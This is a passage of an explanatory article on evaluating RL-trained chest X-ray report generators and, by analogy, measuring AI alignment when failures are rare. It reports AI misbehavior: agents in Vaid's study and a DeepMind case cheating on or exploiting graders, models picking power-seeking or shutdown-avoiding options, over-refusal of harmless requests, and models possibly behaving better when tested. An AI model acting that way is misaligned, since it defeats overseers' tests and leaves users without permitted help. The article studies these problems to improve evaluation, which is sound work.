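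UniRG ranked first on a public leaderboard that uses 1/RadCliQ, a score built largely from the metrics in UniRG's reward. Better evidence comes from four radiologists who checked reports on CheXpert Plus, the version of the Stanford collection that includes reports. UniRG averaged 0.29 clinically significant false statements per report, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 0.49, but its 0.88 significant omissions were only 10% fewer than GPT-5's 0.98. The radiologists did not rate a version of UniRG without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

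The paper says UniRG also does well on rare conditions, but it describes its disease-by-disease results as covering the prevalent ones, and the radiologists' counts don't separate common findings from rare ones. For a 55-year-old woman whose esophagus had been removed, UniRG wrote "No pneumothorax", which a radiologist marked as a clinically significant error.

### EditGRPO: correcting reports during training

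A generator that always writes the same normal report can't learn from GRPO, because every report in the group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) found in *EditGRPO* that plain GRPO drove a general-purpose model towards generic "no finding" reports. They attribute this to the large majority of examinations being normal.

EditGRPO adds better reports to the group. The generator writes five reports, and a program makes a corrected copy of each by comparing it with the radiologist's. It changes one sentence per copy:

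- If a sentence contradicts the reference, the program replaces it with the radiologist's sentence.
- If a sentence contains an unsupported finding, the program replaces or deletes it.
- If the report omits a finding, the program adds the radiologist's sentence about it.

Suppose five identical normal reports each score 0.8 and their corrected copies each score 1.4. The average across all ten reports is now 1.1, so the generator moves towards the copies that mention the missing finding. After training, it writes reports without corrections.

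The reward is the sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro F1 on 14 labels and RaTEScore, and does not include GREEN. The table gives results on MIMIC-CXR, where reinforcement learning used about a quarter of the 146,893 training examinations. Like EditGRPO, "Modified GRPO" leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.268 |
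| Next word only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.358 |
| Next word, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.350 |
| Next word, then modified GRPO | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.363 |
| Next word, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.383 |

The corrections account for more than half of the gain in macro F1, which gives rare findings equal weight.

The results on IU X-ray are much less convincing. EditGRPO raised GREEN from 0.581 to 0.652 there, but macro F1 only from 0.050 to 0.066. In the comparison by Seibold and colleagues, giving every IU X-ray patient the same normal report scored 0.649 on GREEN and 0.040 on macro F1. The test sets may differ, but the trained generator's scores are close to those of the constant report. The trained generator's micro F1 was 0.512 over all 14 labels and 0.084 over five common abnormalities. Most of that difference probably comes from the label "No Finding", which the reward also includes.

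Zhang and colleagues chose micro F1 for the reward because macro F1 gave too weak a learning signal on most datasets. They also tried a bonus for correctly reporting rare conditions. On IU X-ray, macro F1 was 0.055 with the bonus and 0.061 without it. The dataset has so few abnormal cases that a difference this small could easily be noise.

### OraPO: a reward that favors recall

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, designed their reward to penalize missed findings. A language model splits the generated report into single facts and checks which of the reference labels they support. If the patient has *A* abnormalities and the report names *R*, of which *TP* are correct, the reward is

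$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{\beta^2A+R}.$$

As in ROUGE-L, a β above 1 favors recall. Consider a patient with three of the 13 CheXpert labels other than "No Finding".

| Report | F1 | $F_\beta$ with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names one of the three, with no false alarms | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Names all 13 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

With β at 2, listing every abnormality scores higher than a precise but incomplete report.

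OraPO trained its report generator on only 1,000 examinations per collection, chosen to balance the labels. When all eight reports sampled for an X-ray scored zero, it trained the generator to prefer the radiologist's report over its own. Under plain GRPO, every report scored zero in about 30% of the groups during the first 50 steps.

| Test data | Average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
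| MIMIC-CXR | Micro | 0.342 | 0.811 | 0.481 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Macro | 0.242 | 0.891 | 0.357 |
| CheXpert Plus | Macro | 0.237 | 0.832 | 0.341 |
| 200 examinations labeled by radiologists | Macro | 0.234 | 0.641 | 0.288 |

Papers sometimes give only recall and F1, but precision follows from them:

$$P=\frac{F_1\,R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.481\times0.811}{1.622-0.481}=0.34,$$

where *R* now stands for recall. As in the earlier comparison with MLRG, about two of every three findings that OraPO reports are false alarms.

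OraPO's macro recall on MIMIC-CXR is higher than its micro recall, so on average it catches rare findings more often than common ones. Its macro precision is lower than its micro precision, which suggests that it also raises disproportionately many false alarms for rare findings. Chen and colleagues tracked two rare labels during training on CheXpert Plus, pneumonia (2.7% of cases) and fracture (4.05%), and OraPO achieved a higher F1 than plain GRPO on both.

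### Have clinical rewards created the opposite fault?

OraPO's reward led a generator to over-report findings, whereas the clinical reward of 2019 had led to under-reporting. A comparison within the OraPO study supports the view that the reward was responsible. Under GRPO, changing only the reward from label accuracy to the new one raised macro recall on CheXpert Plus from 0.162 to 0.605. Balanced training data may also contribute to the over-reporting because they make rare findings look more common than they are.

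OraPO stops short of reporting every abnormality for every patient. Doing so would give a micro F1 of 0.29, well below OraPO's 0.481, if 16.7% of the labels are positive, as in the version of MIMIC-CXR used in 2019.

Chen and colleagues defend the false alarms by arguing that a missed abnormality can delay treatment, while a false one usually leads only to further review. This is reasonable for a draft that a radiologist will check, provided the radiologist can check so many false findings without missing the real ones. The argument is weaker for a report that goes straight to the treating doctor.

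A developer can choose a reward that balances misses and false alarms differently. CRG, for instance, would make an abnormality worth reporting whenever its probability exceeds the average share of positive labels. *RadHiera* (2025) weights labels by severity because errors about conditions such as pneumothorax carry more risk. This gives pneumothorax more influence on training, but if the weight applies equally to misses and false alarms, the threshold for reporting stays at one half. Separating detection from writing, as CLarGen does, lets a developer change the threshold without retraining the model that writes the report.

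A label-based reward also ignores everything outside the labels. In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, OraPO names all four of the patient's labels correctly but also gives a heart measurement of 55 to 57 mm that is not in the radiologist's report. The reward has no label for measurements, so it does not penalize an invented one.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of these systems needs a metric that was not part of the reward and does not have the same fault. GREEN was not in EditGRPO's reward, but it gives credit for normal statements, so its rise on IU X-ray is weak evidence that the model reports disease better. Gundersen and colleagues also kept GREEN out of their reward and caution that longer reports can inflate it.

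Labels that radiologists assign from the image are a stronger check. OraPO's macro recall was 0.832 on CheXpert Plus, where a program extracted the labels from the reports, but 0.641 on 200 examinations that radiologists had labeled. The two sets also contain different patients, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

The test also needs a separate score for each rare finding, because both 0.641 and 0.832 are averages over 14 labels. A finding present in 1% of patients would occur about twice in 200 examinations and about 23 times in the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR examinations used to test UniRG. With 23 cases, a measured sensitivity of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. An evaluator can add more patients known to have the finding and report both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate in patients without it, since neither figure depends on how common the finding is in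 the test set.

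## Measuring AI alignment when failures are concentrated in rare cases

Tests of *AI alignment*, or how far an AI system does what its developers and users intend, have a similar problem. Most requests to a chatbot are ordinary, just as most statements in a chest X-ray report are normal. Serious failures may occur in only a few situations, such as a request for help with a weapon or a description of a medical emergency. An average over typical requests can hide these failures, much as label accuracy hides a missed pneumothorax. This comparison is an inference from the fact that both measures average over mostly ordinary cases. It does not appear in the alignment studies, and it fits some parts of the problem better than others.

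### Two models and 10,000 prompts

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 prompts, 50 are hazardous, meaning a bad answer could do serious harm. Model A fails 20 of the hazardous prompts (40%) and no others. Model B handles every hazardous prompt correctly but makes a trivial mistake, such as clumsy formatting, on 50 ordinary ones.

| | Failures on 50 hazardous prompts | Faults on 9,950 ordinary prompts | Passed overall | Passed, hazardous prompts only |
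|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 60% |
| Model B | 0 | 50 | 99.5% | 100% |

A ranks first on the overall score. B would rank first if a serious failure counted for more than 2.5 trivial ones, but B also ranks first on a separate score for the hazardous prompts, which needs no weights.

### How many prompts a test needs

Most tests use far fewer prompts than a model will receive in use. If a model fails each prompt with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent prompts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* after a clean test is the value that makes this probability 5%:

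$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Model A's overall failure rate is 0.2%, so it has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 random prompts without a failure.

Those 1,000 prompts include about five hazardous ones. If a model passes all five, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate for hazardous prompts. Model A's failure rate of 40% is within that bound.

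A developer can do much better with *stratified sampling*, which means testing each kind of prompt separately. Suppose the developer writes 500 hazardous prompts and draws 500 ordinary ones. If $f_h$ and $f_o$ are the failure rates in the two groups, and hazardous prompts make up 0.5% of real use, the overall failure rate is

$$F=0.005\,f_h+0.995\,f_o.$$

For model A, the standard error of *F* falls from 0.14 percentage points with 1,000 random prompts to 0.011 with the stratified sample. The developer also learns that A fails about 40% of hazardous prompts, give or take four points. For model B, the standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.31 because the sample has fewer ordinary prompts in which to find trivial faults, but this is usually worth accepting for a more precise estimate of hazardous failures.

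If a model passes all 500 hazardous prompts, its failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.6%, so hazardous failures affect at most 0.003% of all prompts. Reaching the same bound with random prompts would take 100,000 of them.

Both parts of the method need outside knowledge, because someone has to recognize in advance which prompts are hazardous and write prompts that resemble the ones people really send. The 0.5% weight is also an estimate. An error in it distorts *F* but not $f_h$, which is a good reason to publish the two rates as well as their weighted sum.

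### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Sometimes a model passes every hazardous prompt a developer can practically test, but will face a thousand times as many in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gets more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that draws a refusal on the first try may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

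The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, and they grow as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and assume that among the riskiest prompts the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If one prompt in *n* has a score above $\psi_n$, then

$$\log\frac1n=a\,\psi_n+b.$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Every tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction, which is two thirds in the invented example below.

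| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Risk can also build up without any single dangerous prompt. The chance of at least one failure over *n* prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is 63% for 100,000 prompts with a probability of one in 100,000 each.

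Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several powers of ten, though mostly where the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

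In a second experiment, closer to alignment in the narrow sense, Jones and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. When no system prompt in the small test had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The gain is modest, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

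The forecasts assume that prompts in the test and in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt to the model and customers find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while real use can involve billions of prompts. The method also needs a program that recognizes the unwanted behavior, so it can forecast only failures that someone has already described.

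### Scoring the worst of several answers

*HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, reports a *worst-of-k* score as well as an average. The worst-of-k score is the lowest score among *k* sampled answers to each prompt, averaged over all prompts. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the test has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

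Scoring a model on the worst of *k* answers to each question reveals inconsistency. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and another always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Both average 0.90. With *k* = 10, the first model's score falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, while the second's stays at 0.90.

Worst-of-*k* scoring does little for rare prompts, because it still averages over all prompts. If model A's failures are random, it passes a hazardous prompt ten times in a row with probability $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. But its score over the 10,000 prompts falls only from 99.8% to 99.5%, the same as model B's. Its score on the 50 hazardous prompts alone would fall from 60% to 0.6%. The 0.6% figure is realistic if the user is an attacker, who can keep asking until the model fails once.

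### Models that refuse everything

Just as a constant report can score well on a text metric, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made up only of hazardous prompts, because it never gives a harmful answer. A fair test also has to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both faults in 21 open models, mostly from earlier generations. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains both truly harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky. The last column is 100% minus both rates, and the last two rows are hypothetical.

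| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer | 100% minus both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 99.0% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 70.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 47.6% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Does everything asked | 0% | 100% | 0% |

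Falcon scores the same as the model that refuses everything when only harm is measured. Subtracting both rates gives the two trivial policies the same score, as CRG does for reports.

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely had a correlation of only −0.03, so a high refusal rate did not indicate safety. Airavata, for example, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave an unsafe answer to more than one in ten harmful ones.

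*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. This appears to be the opposite of what Al Hasan and Biswas found, but both results can be true because the studies tested different models and used different measures. *SSP-Bench* compares refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, while Al Hasan and Biswas count unsafe answers, and a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing it or doing any harm.

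Some researchers combine the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests in an F1 score, which is riskier than subtracting one from the other. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats a refused harmful request as a true positive and a refused harmless one as a false positive. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, refusing everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A model that refuses half the harmful requests and no harmless ones also gets 0.67. The score for refusing everything depends on the share of harmful requests in the test.

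*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in risk: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous germ, and one about a toxin or a protein from a germ under strict legal control. Refusal rates across 19 recent models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper measures whether a model refuses the right requests using *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Grok 4.20 had the highest value, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's value was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

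Youden's J counts refusing the riskiest requests as correct. Weidener and colleagues describe their prompts as legitimate research, so a biologist could reasonably call some of those refusals errors too. At the riskiest level, nine of 18 models also gave partial help with warnings, which a score of refused or not refused can't represent.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept over-refusal. In 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, using classifiers that block some harmless cybersecurity requests along with dangerous ones. This amounts to a low reporting threshold, based on the view that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the over-refusal rate, so readers can judge the trade-off.

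Refusals can also distort tests of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test and handed them to an older model. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted refusals as failures.

### When a guess scores better than "I don't know"

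Grading can also push models the other way, towards answering when they should hold back. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Guessing therefore always gives a higher expected score, however small *p* is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other well-known benchmarks.

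With the one-point radiology metric from the first section, the best-scoring answer is also the one most likely to match, however harmful an error would be.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
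| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose such a penalty, stated in the question itself. With a penalty of *L* points for an error, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)L>0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

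If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. This threshold has the same form as the one for reporting an abnormality, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm.

In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how grading affects the choice of a remedy. They had a model answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

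| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

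When the question stated the penalty, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher, so scores on tests with penalties need to be compared with a trivial baseline, as scores on refusal tests do.

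Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a language model only continues patterns of text and has no internal sense of what it knows, so it fills gaps with plausible inventions however it is graded. They accept that incentives may make these inventions less frequent, but argue that only an outside system that checks facts and blocks unsupported answers can stop them.

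The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether better grading could eliminate invented facts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that it can reduce them. Training models with a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% of questions unanswered, which also counts against the claim that a model can't abstain without outside help. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call that a learned pattern too, but the user still gets fewer false answers.

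Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad and that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could do well on their test by following the stated penalty and still misjudge how bad an error would be when the user doesn't state one.

### Agents that cheat after seeing others cheat

An evaluation can sample every kind of prompt and still leave out the condition that causes the failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told them not to tailor the code to the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

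Vaid then let agents work in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same.

In the formula for stratified sampling, an evaluation of agents working alone gives the accepted cheat a weight of zero. If agents in real use saw one in 10% of their tasks, the overall rate would be

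$$0.9\times0.07+0.1\times0.94=0.157,$$

more than twice the rate in the test. Running more agents alone would only estimate the 7% more precisely.

A large sample with no failures can be misleading if it covers too few situations. In networks of 256 agents with a planted cheater, cheating on one programming problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Applying the 3/*n* rule to the second result alone would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the cheating rate, but the rule holds only for independent trials drawn from the full range of situations. Thousands of agents working on one problem are closer to one trial repeated many times.

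The condition under which failures concentrate can be as small as a sentence. When agents worked alone and read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and didn't see that sentence. Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated.

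The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models and both small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view. Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often the condition arises in practice.

In a Google DeepMind case described by Import AI (2026), a hundred agents were working on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, though nobody had planted a cheat. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through the agents' shared library, and they used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

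### Judges that prefer polished answers

Nobody can read millions of answers, so alignment tests rely heavily on language-model judges. If these judges prefer fluent answers to correct ones, they can pass a bad answer because it is well written.

Presentation influences AI models used as judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. The answers in each pair were equally correct, so the result doesn't show that formatting can outweigh an error.

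*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) comes closer by comparing a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English with its accuracy when the correct answer is in another language. When the question was in the other language, some judges almost always chose the English answer, so they must often have chosen a wrong answer over a right one. Other judges almost always chose the answer in the language of the question. However, language is only a rough proxy for fluency.

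There is less evidence about judges' preference for confident answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone, even in wrong answers, as a known bias of judges, but describes its size only as "variable". The instructions to judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) warn against confidence and formatting. How often a polished wrong answer beats a plain correct one probably depends on how hard the error is to spot.

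Al Hasan and Biswas found another weakness, which matters more for rare failures. Their two judges gave very similar figures for over-refusal but substantially different ones for unsafe answers, the outcome that a safety test most needs to measure.

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it catches, just as a label extractor's false alarms can outnumber real cases of a rare condition. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures and 1% of acceptable answers. Among 10,000 random answers from model A, it flags 18 of the 20 real failures and about 100 acceptable answers, so the failure rate appears to be 1.2% instead of 0.2%. Among 500 answers to hazardous prompts, it flags 180 of 200 failures and three acceptable answers. Stratified sampling makes a mediocre judge much more useful, as long as its mistakes aren't concentrated among the hazardous prompts.

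### Where the comparison with radiology breaks down

Alignment researchers can obtain test cases more easily than hospitals can. A hospital can test a report generator on pericardial effusion only if it has scans from patients with the condition, but an AI developer can write 500 hazardous prompts in an afternoon, or have a model write 100,000, as Jones and colleagues did.

Radiologists, however, know most of what they are looking for. They have lists of findings, an image to check and colleagues who can write a reference report. The lists are incomplete (CheXpert's 14 labels omit over-inflated lungs, for example), but a radiologist who reads the image can notice what is missing. An alignment failure may be of a kind that nobody has described, in which case it belongs to no stratum and no judge has instructions to look for it.

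Some random prompts are worth keeping in every test because they can turn up failures that nobody thought to list, but they are a weak safeguard. A failure that affects one prompt in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 random ones, and if it does appear, someone still has to recognize it as a failure.

The share of patients with a pneumothorax doesn't change because a report generator is bad at finding one, but hazardous prompts may become more common where a chatbot fails, because attackers look for weaknesses and tell others about them. Weights based on last month's use would then understate the risk. In a related effect, one accepted cheat by Vaid's agents led to more, whereas a wrong report on one patient doesn't make the next report wrong.

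Finally, a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. X-ray report generators don't have this problem, because they get the same kind of image in a test as in a clinic. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that models behave the same way in tests as in use. Experiments are needed to find out how often current models behave differently in tests, because this can't be calculated from the sampling arithmetic. If a model always recognized a test, the 3/*n* bound would apply only to its behavior during tests, however many hazardous prompts it passed.
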